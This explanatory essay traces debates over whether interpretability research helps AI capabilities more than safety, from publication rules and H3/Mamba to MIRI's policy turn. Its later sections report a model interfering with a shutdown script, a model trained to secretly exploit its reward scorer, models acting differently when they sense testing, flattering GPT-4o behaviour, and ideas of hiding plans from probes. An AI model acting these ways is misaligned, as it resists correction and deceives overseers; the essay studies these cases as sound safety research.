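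Kross also imagined a sealed laboratory that studies interpretability and can read outside research. If it releases nothing, it cannot help anyone else align AI. If it tells only the leading AI companies, they are likely to use the results to improve their models, whatever they intend. If it publishes, everyone else can do the same. Closed sharing is meant to avoid these problems by finding recipients who will use the results only for alignment. Kross allowed that an organization might be able to do this but saw little evidence that the leading companies were trying. He thought a catastrophe would become more likely as the number of safety-minded people in interpretability grew.

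### Doing something else instead

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) that too many people were going into interpretability for what it could achieve. At the end of one advanced training programme that June, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. He spent most of the post questioning whether the research helps safety at all, but he also thought it might be harmful. He expected engineers to find insights easier to use for speed than for oversight, because speed is easier to measure than safety.

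He concluded that the world was not coordinated enough for public interpretability research, and that the results would become too dangerous to publish once they were useful. He therefore mainly recommended improving coordination. He wanted more people to work on technical AI governance, tests for dangerous capabilities, and a culture of safety that would slow capabilities research. He still wanted some people to keep working on interpretability.

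Segerie later concluded that he had been basically wrong about the danger of publishing. Interpretability had not significantly improved capabilities by then, and he thought it could more easily help remove an ability from a model than add one. But he wouldn't have been very surprised if it someday led to a new kind of AI that learned from much less data. He still believed that other work deserved priority, so the case for doing less interpretability doesn't have to depend on Soares's ordering claim.

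In October 2024, the forum user plex asked why so many people were doing interpretability research. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* begins with the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, and plex wondered how enthusiastic the scientists would have been if they had thought of their work as preparation for killing millions of people. plex argued that interpretability lets AI companies find inefficient parts of their models, which gives them a commercial reason to encourage researchers who believe they are working purely on safety.

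The rule plex proposed is to ask "Who will cite my work?" instead of whether one can imagine a good use for it. This is a useful check on wishful thinking, since almost anyone can imagine a good use for their own research. It is less useful for deciding what to publish, because citations come after publication and everybody may cite a very successful safety paper.

We also can't tell from a company's motive for supporting research which effect will be larger. A commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* doubted its account of that motive. The commenter argued that if interpretability helps capabilities mainly by giving the whole field better intuitions, no single company captures the benefit, and companies usually neglect such research. In a later review, plex mostly stood by the argument but mentioned other explanations from the comments, such as that interpretability prepares people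 for ordinary machine learning jobs and that companies already have the skills to judge it.

### A wasteful circuit

Suppose researchers studying a leading language model find a circuit that recalculates something an earlier layer has already stored. Removing the circuit would make the model 5% cheaper to run without changing its answers. The method they used to find it might also help auditors discover what information a model stores during a conversation.

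The case is invented but plausible. Attention sinks are places in the input that attract much of a transformer's attention but often carry little meaning, and Potts notes that studying them closely helped researchers make fundamental improvements. No one in this dispute discussed the circuit in this example, but their rules suggest the following advice.

| Position | What to do about the circuit |
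|---|---|
| Soares | Share it inside the network if it could significantly advance capabilities. Members do not use it to build cheaper models. |
| 1a3orn | Release the method as software so that many people can use and improve it. |
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Show it to a few trusted people first. Publish widely if it turns out to be a quirk of one model. |
| Nanda | Publish if it teaches people something about how models work. Be wary if it only tells engineers what to delete. |
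| Shovelain and McKernon | Publish if it is too specific to matter elsewhere. Otherwise tell only selected people. |
| Kross | Treat it as dangerous unless it also helps people steer the model. |
| Segerie in 2023 | Keep it private, and consider working on coordination instead. |
| plex | Ask who will cite it. If the answer is mostly companies building larger models, choose a different project. |

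Several of these answers depend on whether the waste is specific to one model or common to all transformers. A researcher who has examined only one model may have to study others to find out. By then the researcher would understand the waste well enough to fix it in every transformer, so assessing the risk would also increase it.

The answers also depend on who found the circuit. Outsiders usually cannot examine the weights of the most advanced commercial models, so the discoverers would probably work for the company that built the model. That company could remove the circuit immediately, with or without a published paper. Keeping the finding secret would stop only its competitors from saving money, which the company might want anyway. To prevent the capability gain altogether, the company would have to give up the saving itself, as Soares's commitment on use would require. Most of the other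 rules regulate publication and would still let the company keep the saving.

### What organizations adopted

Olah had described Anthropic's procedure for publishing research by March 2023. The company did not consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It decided on each release separately, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sent difficult cases to a formal review. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regarded as safe. That month, a LessWrong user linked to his description in a post asking which organizations had policies on dangerous information, other than Conjecture, an AI start-up that evidently had one.

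Anthropic's procedure is close to what Hobbhahn and Chan recommended a few weeks later. It regulates what leaves the company but, at least as Olah described it, does not limit how colleagues use a result internally. Outsiders also cannot check how often the reviewers hold something back.

As of October 2026, no network of the kind Soares proposed is publicly known, nor is any publication rule shared across the field. A closed network might be hard to see from outside, but the visible collaboration has been open. In January 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT and many other organizations published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al.), a joint list of the field's unsolved problems. The paper shows that people at competing organizations can work together on interpretability without the commitments Soares wanted. It doesn't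 show that they would publish a finding they thought dangerous, since a list of problems reveals much less than a solution would.

By 2025, some prominent people were asking for more of the practical use that he had hoped to restrict. In August, Potts urged researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analyzing a model to improving it. Amodei wrote the same year that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain a unique advantage, especially in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a decision. He told competitors who disliked this to invest more in interpretability themselves.

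## 2022 to 2026: what interpretability has given to capabilities and to safety

Both sides of the publication dispute had few real cases to cite. They most often cited H3, or "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a language model design from December 2022. Its designers drew partly on a discovery about how transformers work, and they published enough measurements for a rough estimate of how much that discovery helped.

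### Induction heads and H3

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, which let a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in a text. If a story introduces Mira Lund and "Mira" appears again a page later, an induction head helps the model predict "Lund", even if the name never occurred in its training data.

The mechanism needs two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier words to later ones. The first head labels each word with the word before it, so "Lund" carries the label "Mira". When the model reaches the second "Mira", a head in a later layer finds the word with that label, "Lund", and copies it as the prediction for the next word. Olsson's team argued that such heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from the text in front of it.

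Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) designed the language model H3 to do without most attention heads, because attention takes a lot of computation. A transformer compares every word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. A state space model instead processes the text in order and updates a summary of fixed size, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length. But these models were worse at predicting text. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues used two artificial tasks from the research on induction heads in their paper, *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

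In one task, the model reads a string of symbols containing a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model must recall which symbol followed it the first time. In the other task, associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then another "a", and must answer 2. Attention solved both tasks, but two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did not. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs had trouble both remembering what came after a particular symbol and comparing symbols in different places.

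The H3 layer has two memories to make up for this. One holds the last few symbols, and the other can hold a symbol for the rest of the text. When the model in the example reads 2, the short memory still contains "a". The layer multiplies the two signals together, which lets the 2 into the long memory. When "a" returns at the end, a second multiplication lets the 2 out again. In symbols, the layer computes

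Q × long(short(K) × V),

where Q, K and V are three differently weighted copies of the input.

The team then trained language models with about 125 million weights on ordinary web text. The last column of the table gives their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Marker task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
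|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Gated State Spaces trailed the transformer by 3.4 points, and H3 closed 3.0 points of that gap. The researchers had used toy tasks to diagnose a fault, and their repair worked on real text. This is much like the route from understanding to capability that worried Soares.

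More surprisingly, H3 beat the transformer by one point when the team kept two attention layers. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers also beat it, by 0.8 points, so about four-fifths of the H3 hybrid's advantage was available without the H3 layer.

Larger hybrids did well too. One with 2.7 billion weights reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a big text collection, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. This comparison may favor H3, because the hybrids trained on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 300 billion for a small GPT-Neo model. A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. Fu and colleagues attribute the speed partly to FlashConv, an algorithm unrelated to induction heads that they developed to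 run state space models efficiently on graphics chips.

It is unclear how much of the rest depended on interpretability. Associative recall is older than the research on induction heads (Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it), so anyone could have used it to find the same fault. Olsson's team gave designers a reason to think that such a small puzzle mattered for real language, but nobody knows how long the designers would have taken to try it otherwise.

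### The tests outlast the design

Poli and colleagues designed Hyena as a successor to H3 and made the tests harder, using tasks they describe as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". The tasks included recall, counting and arithmetic, with larger sets of symbols and much longer sequences. They used these tasks to identify three properties of attention that a replacement should keep: it should process a text differently depending on its content, connect words any distance apart, and not need more weights for longer texts.

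H3 did badly on the harder tests. When the sequence was 131,000 symbols long, H3 recalled the right answer 0.6% of the time and Hyena 97.2%. On ordinary language, Hyena did almost as well as a transformer. With 355 million weights, it reached a perplexity of 9.2, against 9.1 for a transformer of the same size, and needed about 18% less computation to train. Hyena saves computation by skipping the comparisons between words, so the saving depends on the length of the text and the shape of the model. It also ran 100 times as fast as an efficient version of attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens, but was slower on short ones.

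If developers' other improvements halve the computation they need every year, an 18% saving would be worth a little over three months of progress. That assumes that leading developers adopted it, that it held up in much larger models and that nobody would have found it anyway. Leading developers don't appear to have adopted it, as no leading language model is known to use H3 or Hyena layers.

A third design in this line had a larger effect. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, combined the H3 layer with another part of the transformer and looked for what was still missing. Dao had worked on both H3 and Hyena. A state space model updates its summary h with each new word x by a rule of the form

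h(new) = A × h(old) + B × x.

In the earlier models, A and B were the same at every step, so the models could not select which words to remember. Gu and Dao illustrate this fault with a task called selective copying, in which the model must remember a few symbols and ignore the filler scattered between them. In Mamba, A and B depend on the word the model is reading, so it can store one word and skip the next.

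Gu and Dao report that a Mamba model with 3 billion weights did as well as transformers with twice as many, and that Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. They credit intuition from two puzzles, selective copying and induction heads. The second came from interpretability, although they treat the importance of induction heads as a hypothesis. Mamba's gain is the largest among the three designs, but much of it has sources other than interpretability. Gu and Dao connect their mechanism to the gates in older recurrent networks, and they needed a new algorithm to make it fast.

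Designers looking for forms of attention that need less compute have since come to use recall tests routinely. In *multi-query* associative recall, a model memorizes many pairs and then answers several questions about them. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) used this task to compare Mamba and other designs with DeltaNet, which corrects an old entry in its memory when new information arrives. *MDN* (2026) describes the task as "highly predictive of language modeling performance". *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) still includes an induction-head test, as well as a test in which a key reappears with a new value.

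A design from this family is now close to the frontier. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights. The announcement, Kimi (2026), ranks it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the other models the company tested. K3 relies on Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of DeltaNet that *MDN* calls "specifically optimized for associative recall". Like the H3 hybrids, K3 keeps some full attention, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists in every fourth layer and in layer 93.

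Moonshot claims that its K3 model gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as its predecessor, K2. That figure covers several changes to the architecture as well as better training methods and data. Sebastian Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that many of K3's parts are more efficient versions of existing ones. Moonshot's announcement does not mention interpretability, and the delta rule, the method of correction behind DeltaNet, dates from 1960.

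In 2023, even people who took H3 as a warning thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. They were right about H3 but too dismissive of related architectures. Even so, the link from induction heads to K3 is weak. Interpretability helped persuade designers that recall was worth testing, but many engineers then spent years finding designs that passed the tests.

### Other gains in performance

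Potts's list of improvements starts in 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to trace which parts of a picture an image classifier was responding to. They used it to find a better classifier, which achieved the best results yet on ImageNet, a popular test of image recognition. Potts also says that steering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity to change its answers, has improved because of causal abstraction, a method for checking whether part of a network plays the same role as a variable in a simple program.

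Olah's best candidate in 2019 for a capabilities gain from interpretability was work on the faint checkerboard patterns that often appeared in computer-generated images. He and his co-authors traced the patterns to a layer that enlarges an image by adding together overlapping patches. Pixels covered by more patches come out too strong. Enlarging the image first and filtering it afterwards removes most of the problem. This made the pictures look better, but it was not an advance on a standard benchmark.

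More recent research uses interpretability to choose training data. Developers usually select examples by having another model rate their quality or by making sure the collection is varied. *From Insight to Action* (2026) instead selects them using features inside the model being trained, on the theory that these better indicate which examples will be useful. To credit interpretability with a gain, researchers would have to show that the resulting model beats one trained on equally many examples chosen by a simpler method, because beating a model trained on random examples would show only that selection helps.

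If this works well, it could matter more than H3 did. A company can change its training data without redesigning its model, and nobody outside the company could tell how it had chosen the data.

### Sparse autoencoders

The features in that research come from sparse autoencoders, which were for several years the field's biggest bet. They are supposed to undo superposition, the overlapping storage of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to describe the activity inside the first. If x is the activity at some point in a language model, the autoencoder approximates it as

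x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is a number measuring how strongly that pattern is present. There may be thousands or millions of features, but training penalizes the autoencoder for using many at once, so nearly every f is zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it, for example "Golden Gate Bridge".

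In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a set of sparse autoencoders for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion weights. As usual, using fewer features made the description of the models' activity less accurate. They also steered the models toward refusing requests by changing selected features. This shows some control over behaviour, which is useful for safety, but refusing more often makes a model safer only if it refuses the right requests.

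Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders had done badly in a practical test. Lewis Smith, Nanda and their colleagues compared two ways of detecting users with harmful intentions. One used classifiers based on sparse autoencoder features, and the other used an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. The feature-based classifiers did noticeably worse on unfamiliar requests, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

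*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites this result along with AxBench, a comparison of steering methods whose title includes the claim "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". In AxBench, telling a model in the prompt what to write about worked better than turning up the feature for that topic.

These results are bad for sparse autoencoders but not for interpretability as a whole, since a probe also uses a model's internal activity. The successful probe is some evidence against the ordering claim, because the team got a useful safety tool without learning how the model worked. Soares would count it as a small gain at best, because detecting a harmful request reveals nothing about the model's own goals.

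### Nanda lowers his hopes

In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. He had once hoped to reverse-engineer whole models, but he no longer saw a way to understand them deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy systems at or above human level. Wiblin summarizes the change as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda now hoped for tools that would catch deception fairly reliably, as one of several imperfect safeguards. That December his team announced that it was concentrating on practical safety problems and would judge its methods by whether they helped solve them.

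Nanda gave several examples of explanations that looked more complete than they were. In one, researchers in David Bau's group had altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have changed its general knowledge. But later researchers found that the altered model might also answer "Rome" when they mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. Nanda's explanation is that the edit added a very strong new record and left the old one in place.

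He thinks the same happens in "unlearning", which aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Present methods mostly suppress the knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can undo the suppression fairly easily. A company therefore cannot rely on unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons before releasing its weights. This also weakens Segerie's suggestion that interpretability could remove an ability more easily than add one.

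Nanda's team got further with simpler methods in a case that at first worried him. A model working through a list of easy maths problems sometimes interfered with a script that was about to shut it down. One of his colleagues read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about its instructions and treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems. When the researchers added an instruction that allowing the shutdown was more important than the task, the interference stopped completely. It did not return even when they told the model that they would delete it and replace it with a better one.

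The researchers had planned to use more sophisticated tools if reading the text failed, but they didn't need them. The result is reassuring about that experiment, but it doesn't show that a model with a real desire to survive would write that desire down.

Written reasoning can also leave things out. In another study that Nanda worked on, models sometimes gave contradictory answers when researchers reversed the order of the items in a comparison, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium. The written reasoning contained arguments for each answer but never mentioned the order. Nanda thinks it will still be hard for a model to carry out a complicated scheme without writing anything down. A model has perhaps a hundred layers, and he estimates that it can do only five or ten real steps of reasoning before it has to produce a word.

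He also bets that a model could learn to hide from tools that examine its internals, but only with great difficulty. If he were locked in a room and planning an escape, he argues, hiding the plan from a good brain scan would be much harder than hiding it from someone reading his notebook. The bet is reasonable for present models, which get little feedback on whether they have fooled a probe, but Soares is worried about systems far more capable than the people examining them.

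### Searching for hidden aims

In March 2025, Anthropic published the closest thing to a real test of Olah's auditing game. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim, while the other three could also examine its weights and training data, and all three found it.

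Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders to find features related to the scoring system, which led them towards the answer. But they could also search the training data and experiment with prompts, so the exercise doesn't show that they needed interpretability. The researchers had planted the aim themselves, and the model wasn't sophisticated enough to mislead the teams about that aim. Amodei presents the exercise as a step towards the brain scan he hopes for, which is fair, though Anthropic was testing its own tools on its own model.

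Anthropic also examined a model's internals before releasing it. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report from September 2025, addresses the problem that models can often detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, another organization, had seen an earlier Claude model write that it might be under evaluation. Anthropic's team looked for internal signals that Sonnet 4.5 was treating a situation as artificial. When they suppressed those signals, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This helped show that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. Outsiders could not repeat the check because they did not have the model's weights.

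Potts was not convinced by this progress in August 2025, after the audit was published but before the system card was. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become extremely flattering that spring. People noticed the problem from its answers, traced it by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the problem, and no internal check had detected it. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging whether a model was safe, he would first invest in a massive amount of hostile testing. He would also invest for the long term in interpretability, because he expects those tests to fail eventually.

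### Which came first?

So far, interpretability has produced nothing that Soares would call a large gain for either capabilities or safety. It has not caused a sudden jump in capabilities, and it has not enabled anyone to aim a powerful system at a chosen goal. The ordering claim is about what happens when the field succeeds, which by this standard it has not yet done.

The smaller gains fit the claim only loosely. H3 appeared in the same year as Anthropic's main paper on induction heads, and the first convincing audit of a hidden aim came more than two years later. But Zeiler and Fergus improved an image classifier with similar methods in 2013. Someone could as easily conclude that modest capability gains have been possible for more than a decade without leading to anything dangerous.

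As Segerie had pointed out, speed is also easier to measure than safety. A team that audits a model and finds nothing wrong cannot tell whether the model is safe or the audit failed, which is why Anthropic had to plant a fault. The published record will therefore tend to contain clearer successes for capabilities, even if interpretability benefits capabilities and safety equally.

One participant in a 2023 online discussion of H3 proposed a different explanation. Anthropic had studied transformers in general, and the participant thought that people who explore without a particular aim mostly find what is easiest to find, which is usually a way to improve capabilities. Another group had focused on what models value and developed activation addition, a steering method. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", took the difference in its internal activity, and added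 that difference while the model was writing something else. The participant wanted more research with this kind of narrow focus. Others replied that exploration can reveal problems nobody knew to look for, and that researchers doing the best interpretability work aren't trying to produce a quick fix. The explanation is plausible but hardly established, since it rests on one example on each side. Activation addition also isn't purely a gain for safety, because better steering can make a model more useful.

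Capabilities have advanced very quickly since 2022, but neither Potts nor Nanda quantifies interpretability's contribution. Nanda attributes the last decade of progress to simple ideas, flexible algorithms and enormous amounts of data and computing power. Potts argues that all major innovations came from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, so interpretability's contribution is large by his broad definition. It is probably very small if only research that recovers mechanisms inside a trained network counts, since even H3 and Mamba needed much else to work.

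Published work could miss important private uses of interpretability. H3 came out of university departments, where researchers are expected to name the work they build on. Companies announcing products are not, and Moonshot's description of K3 gives no history of its ideas. Companies also have more reason to publicize a safety success than a trick that makes their models cheaper to train. Their unpublished work therefore probably leans towards capabilities, though they might also keep some safety tests private, as Hobbhahn and Chan suggested.

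### Research done by AI systems

The balance could change when AI systems do much of the research themselves. Nanda told Wiblin that AI might already be speeding up interpretability more than capabilities. He said coding assistants were good at writing new prototypes but worse at working in the huge, old codebases companies use to train their leading models. His latest group of trainees had been noticeably more productive than earlier ones, and he guessed that language models were a large part of the reason.

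That was in 2025, and assistants have improved since. Kimi reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization late in K3's development. Kernels are the low-level programs that run a model on its chips, and making them faster is straightforward capabilities work. This is again a company's claim about its own model, but it suggests that the advantage Nanda noticed may not last.

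His other argument is that if AI makes thinking and programming plentiful, researchers will be short of chips, and interpretability needs fewer chips because nobody has to train a new language model. An AI system could run thousands of small experiments on an existing one. However, a shortage of chips would also push capabilities researchers towards interpretability, for the same reason as the rising cost of experiments on larger models.

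Faster interpretability would not by itself reverse Soares's order, in which capabilities benefit before alignment does. In the earlier invented example, capability insights began at three units of understanding and alignment needed eight, so progress of one unit a year leaves a dangerous gap of five years. If AI makes the research four times as fast, the gap shrinks to fifteen months. But if AI also lets companies turn each insight into a stronger model four times as fast, they may do as much harm in those fifteen months as they would have in five years. Alignment benefits only if interpretability speeds up more than the work of turning its insights into stronger models.

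Safety research may also be harder to hand over to AI. A misaligned AI might sabotage it, for instance by reporting that its successor is safe. People can check a claim about a model's perplexity by running the model, but they have to use judgment to decide whether an explanation of the model's goals is right. Nanda places interpretability between these two cases, because researchers can test much of it by experiment. He hopes that if people can trust one generation of AI, it will help them develop better checks for the next, but he admits that he does not know whether this will work.

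Wiblin said AI-run research might produce a very different kind of model every few months. Interpretability researchers study models that already exist, so they might finish explaining one just as companies replaced it. Nanda didn't think this made interpretability less promising than other safety work, since AI could speed up the explaining too. Researchers already have to keep up with the move away from attention. The account of induction heads describes how attention heads find and copy an earlier word, but three-quarters of K3's layers use a different mechanism, so researchers have to work out afresh how those layers retain information from earlier text.

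## 2020 to 2026: why MIRI turned to policy, and where that leaves interpretability

Interpretability researchers would find it easier to catch up if companies stopped building new kinds of model. Since 2023, MIRI's main goal has been an internationally enforced halt to the development of more capable general AI. A year earlier, Soares had written that global coordination of this kind was impossible.

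### From "can't be done" to "stop entirely"

In his July 2022 post about other people's plans, Soares imagined the researcher Andrew Critch suggesting political solutions. One was for the leading AI teams to agree not to race each other or neglect safety. Soares thought they had lost that chance by late 2015. He still endorsed attempts to form an alliance, but its members would need leaders who could tell good plans from bad ones, and the alliance would have to end the danger before anyone outside it caused a catastrophe.

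The imagined Critch then proposed global coordination, or regulation by a major government. Soares replied that this "can't be done", although he encouraged people to prove him wrong and to practise on pandemics. He argued that anyone who expected governments to act together on AI later should be able to get them to prepare for the next pandemic now, since the world had just lived through one. He also doubted that coordination would relieve enough pressure, because officials couldn't tell real solutions from bad ones and building an unaligned AI would get cheaper every year. He granted that good enough coordination would save the world, but he expected people to need technical solutions anyway.

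By October 2023, he had turned his doubt about officials into an argument for stopping. This argument is the second of three obstacles in the post where he also argued that a science of AI would increase capabilities long before it solved alignment. He supposes that governments have halted capabilities research, then considers who would get permission to continue.

In the best case Soares describes, everyone agrees that the task is to understand existing AI systems completely. Researchers show this understanding by hand-writing small programs that do things only trained networks could do before, and by predicting strange failures before anyone sees them. Several teams reach this standard and develop competing theories of how larger AI minds will work. Officials could then follow the scientific consensus in deciding who may increase capabilities and by how much. Soares wasn't thrilled about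 relying on officials even then, but he thought a civilization could perhaps survive it.

He expected something much messier. One company would point out how rarely its AI said bad words, and another would report that its tests had found no ability to deceive people. Others would promise to have a large bureaucracy of AIs solve alignment, or to have AIs inform on each other. Officials would struggle to keep refusing everyone, because the people who wanted to race ahead had money and status and the officials wouldn't know which insight was missing.

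Interpretability is one of the few kinds of research that could meet Soares's standard. The modular-addition study used the right method, but its result would count for little by that standard, since programmers could already write code for addition. Soares writes in the same post that interpretability researchers are laying an important foundation stone for a possible science of artificial minds. Until that science exists, their results may also make the officials' work harder. A company could present a clean audit as proof of safety, and an official would have to judge how often such audits miss a hidden aim.

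The third obstacle is that even a good theory of cognition would have to work the first time it mattered. Soares imagines testing a future dictator called Bob by making him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. With a good enough theory, researchers could read an AI's mind and predict how it would think once it had real power, but they would be relying on the theory in conditions where nobody had tested it. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in thousands of cases, but its predictions would be wrong for a spacecraft travelling to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

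Soares concluded that the rallying cry should be to "stop entirely" and find some way around the problem, rather than to pause and give alignment researchers more time. His second choice was to make AI a science again, as long as someone could keep that science from causing a catastrophe first. He based his call to stop on the trouble with officials and his view that alignment and capabilities research are intertwined, so the ordering claim was part of his case for a halt.

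His low opinion of officials had counted against regulation in 2022, but a year later it supported a much more ambitious policy. The two positions are consistent because a complete stop requires less judgement from officials. An inspector can find out whether a large training run is under way without knowing whether the resulting system would be safe. In a forum comment about testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, Soares also wrote that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a test found some. He predicted that people would either train against their transparency tools and end in disaster anyway, or realize they were in deep trouble and look for another route. He preferred to put hard limits on capabilities beforehand.

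### The reasons in the 2024 strategy

In January 2024, MIRI explained its change of direction in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which listed three objectives. The first was to make major governments more likely to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first. The third was research, and Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over it.

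MIRI turned to policy mainly because it thought too little time was left for alignment research. Bourgon thought the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that someone could build a catastrophic AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast put general AI nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, raised partly by one forecast of 52 years.

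MIRI had also become more hopeful about politics. It had long thought an international agreement would be so obviously difficult that a technical solution seemed more promising. Then in March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most viewed web page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum Bourgon attended late that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save the world, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to.

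MIRI said it gave up most of its technical work because the work was too slow. Harlan Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter in April 2024, summarized the change in the same way, as growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hope for agreements between governments. The strategy does not mention interpretability or give the risk of speeding up capabilities, which Soares had warned about, as a reason for moving away from technical research.

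MIRI's staff disagreed about how bad the outlook for research was, and some were more hopeful than Soares and Yudkowsky. According to a footnote, those two believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, recorded her dissent in another footnote. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was what MIRI could do best over the longer term, and she wanted to hire more people for experimental work. She suggested they study how regulators could measure safety properly. She also expected that persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus about the risks would achieve more over the next one to three years than waiting for substantial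 regulation.

### The campaign and what remained of the research

MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, published that May, gives its objective as "Shut it Down". MIRI wanted to reach policymakers, their advisers and the general public, and it planned to be blunter than other organizations. It thought policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they came to believe that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, it asked governments and companies for an "off-switch", the legal and technical preparations that would let them halt dangerous AI development if they later decided to.

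The communications team would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities because it thought nobody could show the most worrying ones until it was too late. It did support others who wanted to demonstrate milder ones. Interpretability might partly solve this problem, because researchers who found a dangerous plan inside a weak system could show it to people before any system could carry it out. MIRI doesn't discuss this possibility in its strategy. Yudkowsky had earlier doubted that such a discovery would stop every developer, but it might be more useful to a campaign aimed at governments than to a single cautious company.

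MIRI started 2024 with two people working on communications, Rob Bensinger and Gretta Duleba, and spent much of the year hiring. It also started a Technical Governance Team to study how regulation could work in practice. The team began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. Stewart's newsletter listed tasks such as looking for weaknesses in companies' voluntary safety policies and answering requests for comment from the European Union, the United Nations and the American standards agency.

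MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", according to a member of its communications team. The team member was replying to a forum user called Roko, who had asked what MIRI was doing with about $20 million in assets, since its website listed a workshop from 2018 and papers from 2015.

MIRI did not shrink much overall. Its status report at the end of 2024 shows that yearly spending from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million, in 2022, to $7.7 million, in 2020. MIRI expected totals of $5.6 million for 2024 and $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025. These totals don't show how much went to research, but MIRI says it began to scale back its alignment programme in late 2020 and 2021, after the failure that Soares announced in 2020, and started moving to communications and governance in 2023. Research was therefore already in decline when policy took its place. At the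 time of the report, MIRI had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for a campaign.

### The book on superintelligence

The largest product of the new strategy was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that an artificial superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with anything like current techniques and understanding. The opacity of trained networks is central to this argument. They describe AI systems as grown rather than crafted, and in an interview for Clearer Thinking, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares and Spencer Greenberg discussed whether anyone can predict what a grown system will do.

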